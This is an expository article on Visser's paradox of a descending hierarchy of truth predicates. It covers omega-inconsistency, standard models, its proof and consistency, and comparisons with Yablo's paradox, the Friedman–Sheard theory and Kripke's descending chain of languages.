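# Visser's paradox of the descending hierarchy of truth predicates

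## Truth predicates, levels of language and ω-inconsistency

Visser's paradox is a result in the theory of truth, named after the Dutch logician Albert Visser. It concerns an endless series of truth predicates, each of which applies only to sentences from further down the series, so that no predicate is the lowest. The natural axioms for such a series lead to no contradiction, but no interpretation of the predicates makes all the axioms true of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Logicians had sorted truth into levels to avoid paradox, and the result shows that sorting alone is not enough. Visser (2019), in *Enayat Theories*, dates the preprint of the argument to 1985 and its publication, in a handbook chapter, to 1989.

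### The liar in arithmetic

The oldest paradox about truth is the liar, often credited to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. Take the sentence "This sentence is not true." If it is true, then things are as it describes, so it is not true. If it is not true, then things are as it describes, so it is true.

One might suspect a trick in the word "this". The formal version of the paradox does without the word. It starts from Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual first-order axioms for the natural numbers, and gives every sentence S a code number, written ⌜S⌝. Claims about sentences then become claims about numbers, which arithmetic can express. Now add a truth predicate, Tr, meant to hold of the codes of true sentences. For each sentence S there is a T-sentence:

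Tr(⌜S⌝) ↔ S

The T-sentence for "2 + 2 = 4" is "'2 + 2 = 4' is true if and only if 2 + 2 = 4". Sentences of this form are instances of the T-schema, which the Polish logician Alfred Tarski made the central test of whether a definition of truth is adequate.

Self-reference comes from the diagonal lemma: for every formula φ(x) there is a sentence ψ such that PA proves ψ ↔ φ(⌜ψ⌝). To construct ψ, let s(n) be the code of the sentence obtained by replacing the variable in the formula with code n by the numeral for n. Arithmetic can express s because this substitution is mechanical. Let d be the code of the formula φ(s(x)), and let ψ be the sentence φ(s(d)). Since ψ is the result of putting the numeral for d into the formula with code d, s(d) is the code of ψ. So ψ is equivalent to the claim that its own code has the property φ.

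The liar follows in two lines. Apply the lemma to the formula "not Tr(x)" to get a sentence λ, and set its equivalence beside its T-sentence:

λ ↔ ¬Tr(⌜λ⌝)

λ ↔ Tr(⌜λ⌝)

Together they give Tr(⌜λ⌝) ↔ ¬Tr(⌜λ⌝), a contradiction. Any theory that extends first-order arithmetic and contains the whole T-schema is therefore inconsistent, which is the form of Tarski's theorem proved in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008). Banning self-reference does little to solve the problem, because the diagonal lemma is a theorem about numbers. Saul Kripke wrote in *Outline of a Theory of Truth* (1975) that Gödel's work had shown self-referential sentences to be "as incontestably legitimate as arithmetic itself".

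Some T-sentences therefore have to be dropped, but Vann McGee showed in 1992 that dropping only the ones that cause trouble does not settle on any one theory. There are uncountably many ways to keep as many T-sentences as possible without contradiction, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* (2005), and many of the resulting theories prove false arithmetical sentences. *Syntax, Truth, Paradox* (Halbach and Rossi, 2024) explains why, using the diagonal lemma. Let φ be any sentence that PA cannot refute, and let γ be a sentence equivalent to "Tr(⌜γ⌝) ↔ φ". If we add the T-sentence for γ, we can replace Tr(⌜γ⌝) by γ, so γ becomes equivalent to "γ ↔ φ". That can hold only if φ does, so a single consistent T-sentence proves φ. We therefore need a principled reason to keep some T-sentences and give up others.

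### Levels, upward and downward

Tarski's levels provide such a reason. Let L₀ be the language of arithmetic, with no truth predicate. L₁ adds a predicate "true₁" for the sentences of L₀, L₂ adds "true₂" for the sentences of L₀ and L₁, and so on. Each truth predicate has T-sentences only for the languages below its own.

The diagonal lemma still provides a sentence λ equivalent to "λ is not true₁", but λ does not produce a liar paradox in L₁. Because λ contains the predicate true₁, it belongs to L₁ and not to L₀. No truth predicate in Tarski's scheme applies to sentences of its own level, so the T-sentence needed to complete the contradiction is missing. If true₁ holds only of true sentences of L₀, then it does not hold of λ, so λ is true, and true₂ holds of it.

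Many accounts describe this more loosely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on self-reference, for instance, the liar sentence "cannot be formed" in the hierarchy. That is true of a sentence that denies its own truth at its own level, but the string of symbols λ is well formed. Kripke objected to talk of prohibitions because, on his reading of Tarski, "there are only theorems on what can and cannot be done" in a classical language.

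The ordinary hierarchy has arithmetic at the bottom and no top. Visser's has a top and no bottom, and it is easiest to describe with the numbers reversed. Call the predicates Tr₀, Tr₁, Tr₂ and so on, with Tr₀ at the top and larger numbers lower down. The T-sentences for predicate number n are

Trₙ(⌜S⌝) ↔ S

for every sentence S whose truth predicates all have numbers greater than n. The table gives a few cases. "Yes" means that the axioms include a T-sentence for that predicate and that sentence.

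| Sentence | Tr₀ | Tr₁ | Tr₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 = 4 | yes | yes | yes |
| Tr₃(⌜2 + 2 = 4⌝) | yes | yes | yes |
| Tr₂(⌜2 + 2 = 4⌝) | yes | yes | no |
| Tr₁(⌜2 + 2 = 4⌝) | yes | no | no |
| Tr₀(⌜2 + 2 = 4⌝) | no | no | no |

If the series stopped at Tr₂, this would be an ordinary Tarskian hierarchy of three levels, numbered from the top down. Tr₂ would apply to arithmetic alone, Tr₁ to arithmetic and sentences with Tr₂, and Tr₀ to all of these and to sentences with Tr₁. But the series is infinite, so although arithmetic still lies beneath all the truth predicates, no truth predicate comes immediately above it.

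This changes how one would specify which sentences are true. In the ordinary hierarchy, one starts with the facts of arithmetic, uses them to fix what true₁ holds of, uses that to fix true₂, and works upward. The descending hierarchy has no lowest predicate to start from. Suppose a sentence applies Tr₅ to every member of an infinite list containing sentences about Tr₆, Tr₇, and so on without end. To evaluate that sentence, one must first know what all those lower predicates hold of, and each of them raises the same difficulty.

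Still, such a regress need not be fatal. The liar is blocked as before, since no predicate has a T-sentence for a sentence that contains it. Perhaps some assignment of truth values satisfies all the T-sentences at once, even though nobody could build it up from a lowest level. Kripke noted in 1975 that standard theorems yield descending chains of languages, and left open whether they could cause trouble. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on self-reference, separate levels are not enough. The hierarchy must also be well-founded, that is, have a lowest level. Otherwise, one can formulate Yablo's paradox in it, a relative of the liar built from an infinite list of sentences. The trouble in Visser's hierarchy is not a plain contradiction, so stating it requires some model theory.

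### Standard models

A model of a theory is a structure in which all the theory's axioms are true. The standard model of PA contains 0, 1, 2 and so on, and nothing else. We can show there are others by adding a new name c to the language of PA, along with the axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. Any finite number of these axioms are true in the standard model if c names a large enough number. By the compactness theorem of first-order logic, a set of axioms has a model if every finite subset has one. So PA together with all the new axioms has a model, and in it c is larger than every ordinary number. Such a structure is called a nonstandard model of PA, and no axiom in the language of arithmetic can rule out all such structures.

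A standard model of a theory with truth predicates consists of the natural numbers and, for each predicate, the set of codes it holds of. Any choice of sets is allowed if it makes the axioms true. To prove that a theory has no standard model, one must therefore show that no choice of sets makes all its axioms true.

Nonstandard numbers also explain why the T-schema comes in two strengths. The local form, which is the one used so far, has a separate T-sentence for each sentence. Given a formula φ(x), it provides Tr(⌜φ(0)⌝) ↔ φ(0), then Tr(⌜φ(1)⌝) ↔ φ(1), and so on. The uniform form covers them all with a quantifier:

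∀x (Tr(⌜φ(ẋ)⌝) ↔ φ(x))

The dot means that the numeral for x is inserted into the formula before the code is taken. In a nonstandard model, the quantifier also ranges over the nonstandard numbers, which the local T-sentences do not cover. When φ contains no truth predicate, adding either form to PA yields no new arithmetical theorems, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on axiomatic theories, although the two forms differ in the models they allow. Visser has urged logicians to pay more attention to local schemas, which "often behave differently from their uniform brethren". In a standard model, however, every number has a numeral, so if all the local T-sentences hold, the uniform ones hold too. A proof that a theory has no standard model therefore needs only the weaker, local axioms.

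### Consistent but ω-inconsistent

Suppose a theory proves that 0 has a property P, that 1 has P, and so on for each natural number. The ω-rule (ω, omega, stands for the sequence of natural numbers) then permits the conclusion that every number has P. The rule has infinitely many premises, so it cannot occur in an ordinary proof, which is finite, and PA does not include it. In a standard model, the conclusion is true whenever all the premises are, because the model contains no numbers besides the ones the premises cover.

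A theory is ω-inconsistent if it proves P(0), P(1), P(2) and so on for some property P, and also proves that some number lacks P. Kurt Gödel introduced the notion in his 1931 paper on incompleteness. An ω-inconsistent theory can still be consistent. The standard example is PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent", assuming that PA is consistent.

This theory is consistent. If it were not, PA alone would refute the added axiom and so prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. Let P(n) be the claim that n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1 from the axioms of PA. Since PA is consistent, each particular number has this property, and PA can verify this by decoding the number and checking it. So the theory proves P(0), P(1), P(2) and so on. But the added axiom amounts to the claim that some number does code a proof of 0 = 1, so the theory also proves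 that some number lacks P. These theorems do not contradict each other, because the theory never proves of any particular number that it lacks P.

The standard model cannot satisfy such a theory. In any model of the theory, some number must lack P, but the theory proves of each ordinary number 0, 1, 2, and so on that it has P. The number lacking P must therefore be nonstandard, the code of a "proof" with more steps than any ordinary number can count, and the standard model contains no such number. The same argument shows that no ω-inconsistent theory has a standard model.

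ω-inconsistency is a serious fault in a theory of truth, because the truth predicate is supposed to apply to sentences, and a nonstandard number does not code an actual sentence. Kotlarski, Krajewski and Lachlan showed in 1981 that one well-known theory of truth has nonstandard models in which the truth predicate holds of a disjunction of nonstandard length, although every disjunct is 0 ≠ 0. That theory also has a standard model, so one can set the strange ones aside. An ω-inconsistent theory has no standard model. The best-known example is the theory FS, of Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard. *Development Processes* (2025) counts ω-inconsistency as the main philosophical drawback of FS, and proposes to rescue the theory by letting the extension of the truth predicate change in stages, with standard arithmetic at each stage. Halbach and Rossi conclude more generally that a consistency proof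 does not show a theory of truth to be free of paradox, since the theory may still exclude the standard model.

A theory can lack a standard model without being ω-inconsistent, however. *On Gödel's "Much Weaker" Assumption* (Salehi 2022) presents an argument for this that goes back to Georg Kreisel in 1955. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence κ that is equivalent to "PA together with κ is ω-inconsistent". If κ were true, PA with κ would have a standard model, so it could not be ω-inconsistent, and κ would be false. Hence κ is false, which means that PA with κ is not ω-inconsistent. But PA with κ has no standard model, because its axiom κ is false of the ordinary numbers.

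The defects therefore form a scale. A contradictory theory proves everything, so it is ω-inconsistent, and an ω-inconsistent theory has no standard model, but neither converse holds. The defects also differ in how many uses of the ω-rule are needed to derive a contradiction. If a theory is ω-inconsistent, one use is enough. From P(0), P(1), P(2) and so on, one infers that every number has P, which contradicts the theory's theorem that some number does not. If a theory merely lacks a standard model, one may have to apply the rule to its own conclusions, perhaps many times, before a contradiction appears.

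The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on axiomatic theories places Visser's result, that PA with the T-sentences for the descending predicates has no standard model, at the weakest point of this scale. It matters here that Tr₀, Tr₁, Tr₂ and the others are separate predicates. When Halbach and Rossi instead make the level number a variable, so that a single sentence can generalise over levels, they derive an outright contradiction.

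## Visser's theorem and its proof

Visser's theorem is that the theory consisting of PA and all the T-sentences of Trₙ for every number n has no standard model. The theorem appears in Visser's 1989 chapter *Semantics and the liar paradox*, a survey of the semantic paradoxes. The chapter appeared in the *Handbook of Philosophical Logic* and again in its second edition in 2004.

### The proof

The proof uses an infinite list of sentences Y₀, Y₁, Y₂ and so on. Yₙ is the claim that Trₙ holds of none of the later sentences on the list:

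Yₙ: ∀m > n ¬Trₙ(⌜Yₘ⌝)

Each sentence mentions the codes of later ones, which mention the codes of still later ones, so it may not be obvious that such a list exists. The trick behind the diagonal lemma produces it. Take this string of symbols, which has two kinds of blank:

∀x > □ ¬Tr□(f(○, x))

Let f(t, n) be the code of the sentence we get from the string with code t by writing n in the squares and the numeral for t in the circle. Arithmetic can express f because filling in blanks is mechanical. Let t be the code of the string displayed above, and let Yₙ be the sentence with code f(t, n). Filling in the blanks shows that Yₙ is ∀x > n ¬Trₙ(f(t, x)), and f(t, x) is the code of Yₓ, as required.

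The only truth predicate in Yₙ is Trₙ, so the axioms include the T-sentence Trₙ(⌜Yₘ⌝) ↔ Yₘ whenever m is greater than n. A contradiction follows if we allow the ω-rule.

1. Suppose Yₙ. Then Trₙ does not hold of Yₙ₊₁, Yₙ₊₂, Yₙ₊₃ or any later sentence, so by the T-sentences of Trₙ all of these are false.
2. Since Yₙ₊₂, Yₙ₊₃ and so on are false, the T-sentences of Trₙ₊₁ show, one at a time, that Trₙ₊₁ does not hold of them.
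3. By the ω-rule, Trₙ₊₁ holds of no Yₘ with m greater than n + 1. That is exactly Yₙ₊₁, which step 1 showed to be false. So Yₙ is false.
4. This argument works for every n, so Y₁, Y₂, Y₃ and so on are all false, and by its T-sentences Tr₀ holds of none of them.
5. By the ω-rule again, Tr₀ holds of no Yₘ with m greater than 0. That is Y₀. But step 3, with n = 0, showed that Y₀ is false.

The proof uses the ω-rule at steps 3 and 5, and the second use depends on conclusions from the first. Both steps are valid in a standard model, so Y₀ would have to be both true and false in any standard model of the theory.

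### Why the theory is consistent

Without the ω-rule, the argument stops at step 2. To see that no other argument leads to a contradiction, suppose we keep only the T-sentences of Tr₀, Tr₁ and Tr₂, and let all the later predicates hold of nothing. Then Y₃, Y₄, Y₅ and the rest are true. Now we let Tr₂ hold of exactly the true sentences that contain only later predicates, then fill in Tr₁ in the same way, and then Tr₀. All three predicates hold of Y₃, so Y₂, Y₁ and Y₀ are false. All the T-sentences we kept are true, and the numbers are the ordinary ones.

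We can cut the hierarchy off at any other level in the same way. The first true sentence on the list always comes just after the last predicate whose T-sentences we keep:

| T-sentences kept | Y₀ | Y₁ | Y₂ | Y₃ | Y₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tr₀ | false | true | true | true | true |
| Tr₀, Tr₁ | false | false | true | true | true |
| Tr₀, Tr₁, Tr₂ | false | false | false | true | true |

Any finite set of axioms contains T-sentences for only finitely many predicates, so one of these truncated models satisfies it. The whole theory therefore has a model by the compactness theorem, so it is consistent.

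The full theory has no last predicate, so the first true sentence cannot have an ordinary number. To find its position, we use the method that gave a nonstandard model of PA. We add the axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on, and for each n the axiom that, for all m > n, Trₙ holds of Yₘ exactly when m > c. A truncated model satisfies any finite number of these axioms if it keeps enough levels and c names the last one, so some model satisfies them all. In that model every Yₙ with an ordinary number is false, and the first item on the list that any truth predicate holds of is number c + 1, which is nonstandard. No sentence corresponds to that item, because it would have to contain a truth predicate with a nonstandard number, and the language has none.

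Consistency can also be proved without models. Visser points out that we can define a predicate that satisfies any finite list of T-sentences. For sentences A and B, for instance, let Tr(x) mean "x is the code of A, and A; or x is the code of B, and B". In a proof from the axioms of the descending hierarchy, we can replace the truth predicates by such definitions, starting with the lowest predicate that occurs. The result is a proof in PA. Hence a contradiction in the theory would give a contradiction in PA, and the theory proves no arithmetical sentence that PA does not already prove.

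### Local and uniform T-sentences

Accounts of the theorem differ on the severity of the defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports only that the theory has no standard model. The zbMATH review of Hannes Leitgeb's 2001 paper *Theories of truth which have no standard models* reports the stronger result that the theory is ω-inconsistent. Halbach (2002), in *Yablo's Paradox*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, places Visser's theorem in a family of paradoxes, most of which yield ω-inconsistency while some yield only the lack of a standard model. The two descriptions of Visser's theorem fit different forms of the T-schema.

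With the uniform form, the theory is ω-inconsistent. The sentences Yₙ do not show this directly, but a variant does. Let Zₙ be the claim that Trₙ fails to hold of at least one sentence on this infinite list:

Zₙ₊₁, Trₙ₊₁(⌜Zₙ₊₂⌝), Trₙ₊₁(⌜Trₙ₊₂(⌜Zₙ₊₃⌝)⌝), …

Suppose Zₙ is false, so that Trₙ holds of every item on its list. Since Trₙ holds of the first item, Zₙ₊₁ is true. Every other item applies Trₙ₊₁ to some sentence, and those sentences are exactly the ones on the list for Zₙ₊₁. By the uniform schema for the formula Trₙ₊₁(x), it follows in one step that Trₙ₊₁ holds of them all. But then Zₙ₊₁ is false, a contradiction. So the theory proves Zₙ for every n, without using the ω-rule. From Z₁, Z₂, Z₃ and so on, it can then prove, one at a time, that Tr₀ holds of each item on the list for Z₀, yet it also proves Z₀, the claim that Tr₀ does not hold of them all.

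The local T-sentences alone give an ω-consistent theory, though it has no standard model. Any formula φ(x) contains only finitely many truth predicates, say none beyond Trₖ. We put a sentence about later predicates into Trₖ if it is true in most of the truncated models, where an ultrafilter gives a coherent definition of "most". We then define Trₖ₋₁ by the same method, and so on down to Tr₀. For any finite set of local T-sentences, we can interpret the later predicates so that the whole set is true, without changing Tr₀ to Trₖ. Every theorem that contains only these k + 1 predicates is therefore true of the ordinary numbers under one fixed interpretation. If φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are all theorems, then "every number has φ" is true under that interpretation, so the theory cannot prove that some number lacks φ. This is why the argument with the Yₙ needs the ω-rule twice.

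### Quantifying over the levels

Visser's predicates are separate symbols, so no sentence of the theory can begin "for every level". In the contradictory variant by Halbach and Rossi, where the level is a variable, the schema is

∀y (Tr_y(⌜φ(ẏ)⌝) ↔ φ(y))

where φ(y) may speak only of levels greater than y. They also assume that for every level there is a greater one, and that "greater" is transitive. Let θ(y) be a formula equivalent to "for every z greater than y, θ(z) is not true at level z". Suppose θ(y). Then θ(z) is false for every z greater than y. Choose one such z. Everything greater than z is also greater than y, so θ fails there as well, and θ(z) is true after all. Hence θ(y) is false for every y. But then θ(z) is not true at level z, whatever z is, and so θ(y) holds.

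This is a finite proof of a contradiction. It does not need the ω-rule, because the theory can state in one sentence that θ fails at every level. According to Halbach and Rossi, the schema is consistent by itself. The contradiction arises only when we add the assumptions about the order of the levels, and the natural numbers satisfy those assumptions.

### One truth predicate instead of many

FS, the Friedman–Sheard theory, has one truth predicate T, which applies to all sentences, including those that contain T. It replaces the T-schema with two rules, by which one may infer T(⌜A⌝) from a proof of A and A from a proof of T(⌜A⌝). Its axioms for T make the negation of A true exactly when A is not, a conjunction true exactly when both parts are, and "every number has P" true exactly when P(0), P(1), P(2) and so on are all true.

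Vann McGee's theorem of 1985 shows that FS is ω-inconsistent. *A Note on McGee's ω-Inconsistency Result* (Stern 2018) gives a short version of the proof. Let γ be a sentence equivalent to the claim that T(⌜γ⌝), T(⌜T(⌜γ⌝)⌝) and so on do not all hold. Suppose they do all hold. Then T holds of γ, and so of the claim that they do not all hold. By the axiom for "every", T also holds of the claim that they all hold. This is impossible, because T never holds of both a sentence and its negation, so FS proves γ. Applying FS's first rule repeatedly to γ then gives T(⌜γ⌝), T(⌜T(⌜γ⌝)⌝) and every further member of the series. FS therefore proves each member, but also proves that some member fails.

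In the 2001 paper, Leitgeb reduces the ω-inconsistency of FS to Visser's theorem. It may seem odd that a theory with one truth predicate should contain an endless series of them, but we can construct the series by stacking. Read Tr₀ as T, Tr₁ as T applied twice, Tr₂ as T applied three times, and so on. The sentence Tr₁(⌜2 + 2 = 4⌝) becomes

T(⌜T(⌜2 + 2 = 4⌝)⌝)

Applying Tr₀ to that sentence puts one T on the outside, so the Tr₁ inside should contribute only one more. This gives the same formula, so the T-sentence connecting the two is trivial. In general, we read Trₘ as m − n copies of T when it occurs inside a sentence to which we apply Trₙ. The axioms of FS extend the match from simple sentences to compound ones, and the first rule makes those axioms available under the outer copies of T. FS therefore proves all the T-sentences of a descending hierarchy, including the uniform ones, and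 is ω-inconsistent for the same reason. Under this reading, the sentences Zₙ all behave like McGee's γ.

The stack has no lowest predicate because one can always apply T once more. If we limit how often a proof may use the two rules, there is again a standard model, as there was when we cut off the hierarchy. In *Notes on ω-Inconsistent Theories of Truth in Second-Order Languages*, Barrio and Picollo (2013) start with an arbitrary set of sentences as the extension of T, replace it with the set of sentences true under that interpretation, and repeat. After n rounds, the result satisfies the axioms and n − 1 uses of each rule.

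Stern also derives McGee's theorem from Löb's theorem. Löb showed that if a theory proves "if A is provable, then A", it also proves A. A sentence is ω-true if prefixing it with any finite number of T's gives a truth. Given the ω-rule, ω-truth meets the conditions that Löb's proof places on provability. FS proves that 0 = 1 is not ω-true, so it proves "if 0 = 1 is ω-true, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem it would then prove 0 = 1.

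### Whether a standard model is necessary

Some logicians accept theories like FS. Barrio and Da Re, in *Truth without Standard Models*, collect their defences before arguing against them. Michael Sheard held that ω-inconsistency is no great obstacle to using such theories. Leon Horsten stressed that all the arithmetical theorems of FS are true. Halbach and Horsten argued that the damage is confined to diagonal sentences about truth, where our intuitions are "pretty much of no use anyway". Shunsuke Yatabe argued, more ambitiously, that ω-inconsistency comes from co-induction, a way of defining infinite objects without a starting point, which computer scientists use to describe processes that never end. On this view, rejecting the theories would mean giving up a useful tool.

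Barrio and Da Re answer Yatabe with an example. They add to PA a sentence A equivalent to "A is true, and it is true that A is true, and so on", with the T-sentences it needs. This definition is co-inductive in Yatabe's sense, yet the resulting theory has a standard model, so co-induction alone does not rule one out.

Their main objection is that a truth predicate for arithmetic should apply to sentences about the natural numbers. We cannot read a theory with no standard model as being about those numbers, however many true equations it proves. Its truth predicate must also hold of things that are not sentences. In Visser's theory, at most one Yₙ with an ordinary number can be true in a given model, because the T-sentences make any two of them incompatible. For any ordinary number n beyond that one, Yₙ is false, so Trₙ holds of some later item on the list. That item cannot have an ordinary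 number, since all the later sentences with ordinary numbers are false. So in every model of the theory, some truth predicate holds of a number that codes no sentence.

FS also has a problem with its own theorems. For each number p, it proves that if p codes a proof in FS, then the conclusion of that proof is true. Yet it also proves that some theorem of FS is not true. Barrio and Da Re conclude that supporters of FS must regard it as unsound whether they accept or reject that last claim. Barrio and Picollo formulate FS in second-order arithmetic, whose quantifiers range over all sets of numbers as well as over numbers. The axioms of this arithmetic rule out nonstandard models, so FS formulated there has no models, although one still cannot derive a contradiction in it. Visser's T-sentences would also have no models in that setting.

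The defences of FS carry over to Visser's theory only in part. Horsten's defence does, since the theory with local T-sentences proves no arithmetical sentences that PA doesn't, and anyone who uses only finitely many levels can have a standard model. Halbach and Horsten's defence is harder to apply. The Yₙ are diagonal sentences, but their T-sentences are the kind that Tarski's levels were supposed to make safe. Someone who relies on the levels to decide which T-sentences to keep can hardly dismiss these as cases where intuition no longer guides us.

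The two theories also differ in what they gain by giving up the standard model. Leitgeb (2007), in *What Theories of Truth Should be Like (but Cannot be)*, argues that no theory can meet every reasonable demand on truth, so we have to weigh one combination against another. *What Mathematical Theories of Truth Should be Like* lists eight of Leitgeb's demands, including that the truth predicate have no type restrictions, that all T-sentences be derivable, and that the theory allow standard interpretations. FS fails the last two but has a truth predicate without levels. Visser's theory fails all three, while an ordinary Tarskian hierarchy, with a lowest truth predicate, fails only the first two.

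## Comparison with Yablo's paradox and Kripke's descending hierarchy

Visser's sentences have a better-known relative that uses only one truth predicate. The philosopher Stephen Yablo included it in a 1985 paper on truth and published it separately in 1993. The list is

Yₙ: ∀m > n ¬Tr(⌜Yₘ⌝)

so each sentence is the claim that none of the later ones is true. Erasing the index from Trₙ in Visser's sentences gives exactly this list, as Visser has remarked. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Yablo Paradox*, the two arrived at their versions independently.

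The informal argument begins by supposing that some sentence Yₙ is true. Then no later sentence is true, so Yₙ₊₁ is not true. But nothing after Yₙ₊₁ is true either, so Yₙ₊₁ is true, which is a contradiction. Hence no sentence on the list is true. But then nothing after Y₀ is true, so Y₀ is true, which is again a contradiction.

At first Yablo gave the example little importance because it posed no new technical problem for the leading formal theories of truth. Partly because Kripke prodded him, he came to see it as a challenge to anyone who explains the paradoxes by circularity.

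With a single truth predicate, however, the liar makes the full T-schema inconsistent even without Yablo's list. To learn anything from the list, we have to select a few T-sentences that leave the liar out, and a critic may ask why we chose those. Visser's levels fix the choice in advance, allowing every T-sentence used in his proof and none for a liar sentence at its own level. Cutting the hierarchy off at any level restores a standard model, which suggests that the endless descent is responsible for the paradox.

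Forster (2004), in *The Significance of Yablo's Paradox without Self-Reference*, reached this diagnosis starting from Yablo's paradox. If we put sentence number i at level −i, each sentence concerns only lower levels, as Tarski's approach requires, but the paradox remains. Forster attributed this to the lack of a lowest level, and suspected that languages arranged in this way have no intelligible semantics. Yablo likewise wrote in 2006 that Tarski's solution requires the sequence of languages to end in a bottom-level language. An example of Kripke's will show that both diagnoses are slightly too strong.

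### Local and uniform principles for Yablo's list

Ketland (2005), in *Yablo's Paradox and ω-Inconsistency*, worked out which assumptions turn the list into a formal contradiction. The diagonal lemma provides a single formula Y(x) for which PA proves

∀x (Y(x) ↔ ∀y > x ¬Tr(⌜Y(ẏ)⌝))

and we get the sentences Yₙ by putting numerals for x. Since this equivalence is a theorem, any trouble must come from the principles about truth.

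Suppose first that we add only the local T-sentences for Y₀, Y₁, Y₂ and so on. Write F(n) for "Tr holds of Yₙ". For each number n, the theory then proves

F(n) ↔ ∀y > n ¬F(y)

As in the informal argument, F(n) leads to a contradiction, so the theory proves that F fails for 0, 1, 2 and so on. But since F(0) fails, the equivalence for 0 implies that F holds for some greater number. The theory is therefore ω-inconsistent.

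The theory is still consistent even if we also add the T-sentences for all arithmetical sentences. Ketland's model resembles the nonstandard model of Visser's theory. Tr holds of the arithmetical sentences true in Ketland's model and of one "Yablo sentence" with a nonstandard number. Every Yₙ with an ordinary number is therefore false, and its T-sentence is true.

The uniform principle, ∀x (Tr(⌜Y(ẋ)⌝) ↔ Y(x)), leads to an outright contradiction. It combines with the equivalence for Y(x) to give

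∀x (F(x) ↔ ∀y > x ¬F(y))

Ketland points out that this is contradictory whatever F means, if the order is transitive and has no last element. The contradiction that Halbach and Rossi derive using a variable for the level has the same form.

A contradiction requires both generalisations. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory is again consistent but ω-inconsistent if we keep the uniform truth principle and stipulate the sentences of the list one at a time, instead of deriving them all from one formula.

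Erasing Visser's indices thus makes the defect worse:

| T-sentences | Visser's separate predicates | Yablo's single predicate |
|---|---|---|
| Local | no standard model, but ω-consistent | ω-inconsistent |
| Uniform | ω-inconsistent, but consistent | contradictory |

With a single truth predicate, "Tr holds of nothing after Yₙ" immediately implies "Tr holds of nothing after Yₙ₊₁", which is Yₙ₊₁. In Visser's version, the first claim concerns Trₙ and the second concerns Trₙ₊₁. Deriving the second from the first requires infinitely many local T-sentences, and so an additional use of the ω-rule.

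### The charge of circularity

Yablo called the 1993 article "Paradox without self-reference" because every sentence on the list concerns only later ones. Graham Priest replied in 1997 that the self-reference is merely hidden. In the informal argument, we refute Yₙ for an arbitrary n and conclude that no sentence on the list is true. On Priest's account, because this reasoning contains a variable, it depends on which numbers satisfy the formula Y(x), and not only on the T-sentences of Y₀, Y₁, .... Y(x) is a fixed point of the same kind as the liar, and Priest glosses it as the predicate "no number greater than x satisfies this predicate".

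Priest argues that we cannot avoid the formula by refuting each sentence separately and then applying the ω-rule, because no finite reasoner really applies a rule with infinitely many premises. We know that every premise has a proof only because we have a uniform method for producing the proofs, and that method uses the variable again.

In reply, Hannes Leitgeb and Roy Cook observed that fixed points are very common. A sentence S is a fixed point of a predicate if the theory proves that S holds exactly when the predicate applies to ⌜S⌝. For example, "2 + 2 = 4" is a fixed point of "x = x, and 2 + 2 = 4", and the same construction works for every other sentence. Every formula with one free variable is likewise a fixed point. Most of these are harmless, so being a fixed point cannot by itself explain a paradox. Priest could answer that we construct Y(x), unlike "2 + 2 = 4", from its own code,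 but this relies on a stricter notion of circularity than the provable equivalence supplies.

Cook also gave a version of the list that does without the diagonal lemma. It uses names S₁, S₂, S₃ and so on, and stipulates that each name stands for an infinitely long conjunction:

S₁: S₂ is false, and S₃ is false, and S₄ is false, …

S₂: S₃ is false, and S₄ is false, and S₅ is false, …

Cook proved that this version contains no fixed points. But it requires infinitely long sentences and rules for reasoning with them, so Priest's doubts about finite reasoners also apply. In *ω-Circularity of Yablo's Paradox*, Çevik (2020) proposes a compromise in which the paradox is not self-referential in the classical sense but becomes circular at the first infinite stage.

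Cook's method also turns many other circular paradoxes into endless lists. Its simplest version turns the liar into Yablo's list. A ring of three sentences, each the claim that the next is false, becomes a list in which each sentence is the claim that those 1, 4, 7 and so on places later are all false. Neither the ring nor the list has a consistent assignment of truth values. A ring of two sentences has one, with one sentence true and the other false, and so does its list. Levels exclude all such rings, because each sentence would have to be at a lower level than itself, but the lists fit into levels that go down forever.

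Priest's charge of circularity applies to Visser's sentences only in part. We construct them by diagonalization from a template that refers to its own code, and we need a uniform argument to see that the refutation works for every n. But the language has no formula that corresponds to Priest's Y(x). Such a formula would have to use Tr₀ when x is 0, Tr₁ when x is 1, and so on, and a formula can contain only finitely many truth predicates. The circularity is therefore in our description of the list, and no predicate on the list has the form Priest identified.

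The template cannot account for the paradox either, because the truncated hierarchies contain the same sentences, made from the same template, and have standard models. Anyone who prefers to avoid the template can put Visser's indices into Cook's infinite conjunctions, with the same drawback as before.

### Kripke's chain of languages

Kripke's question about descending languages arose from the notion of groundedness. To find out whether "What Ann said is true" is true, we look at what Ann said, and if that is also about truth, we look at the sentences it refers to, and so on. A sentence is grounded if this process ends in sentences that do not mention truth. "This sentence is true" is ungrounded, and so is every sentence on an infinite list in which each is the claim that the next is true.

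Kripke was surprised to find that Tarski's levels do not obviously guarantee groundedness. In 1975 he did not know whether a descending chain of languages L₀, L₁, L₂ and so on, each with a truth predicate for the next, could produce ungrounded sentences, "or even quite how to state the problem".

Several later writers assumed that Kripke had obtained the chain from the compactness theorem, in which case its models would have to be nonstandard. Kripke corrected them in *Ungroundedness in Tarskian Languages* (2019), explaining that the chain came from a 1968 paper by Joseph Harrison on recursive pseudo-well-orderings and has a standard model. This looks like a counterexample to Visser's theorem, since the truth predicates descend forever even though the model contains only the ordinary numbers.

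A well-ordering is a linear order with no infinite descending sequence. A recursive pseudo-well-ordering is a linear order that a computer program can decide and that has infinite descending sequences, none of which is hyperarithmetic. A set or sequence is hyperarithmetic if it is definable at some level of an ordinary upward Tarskian hierarchy over arithmetic, continued past the finite levels along a computable well-ordering. So no program can list one of these descending sequences, and no formula of arithmetic can define one.

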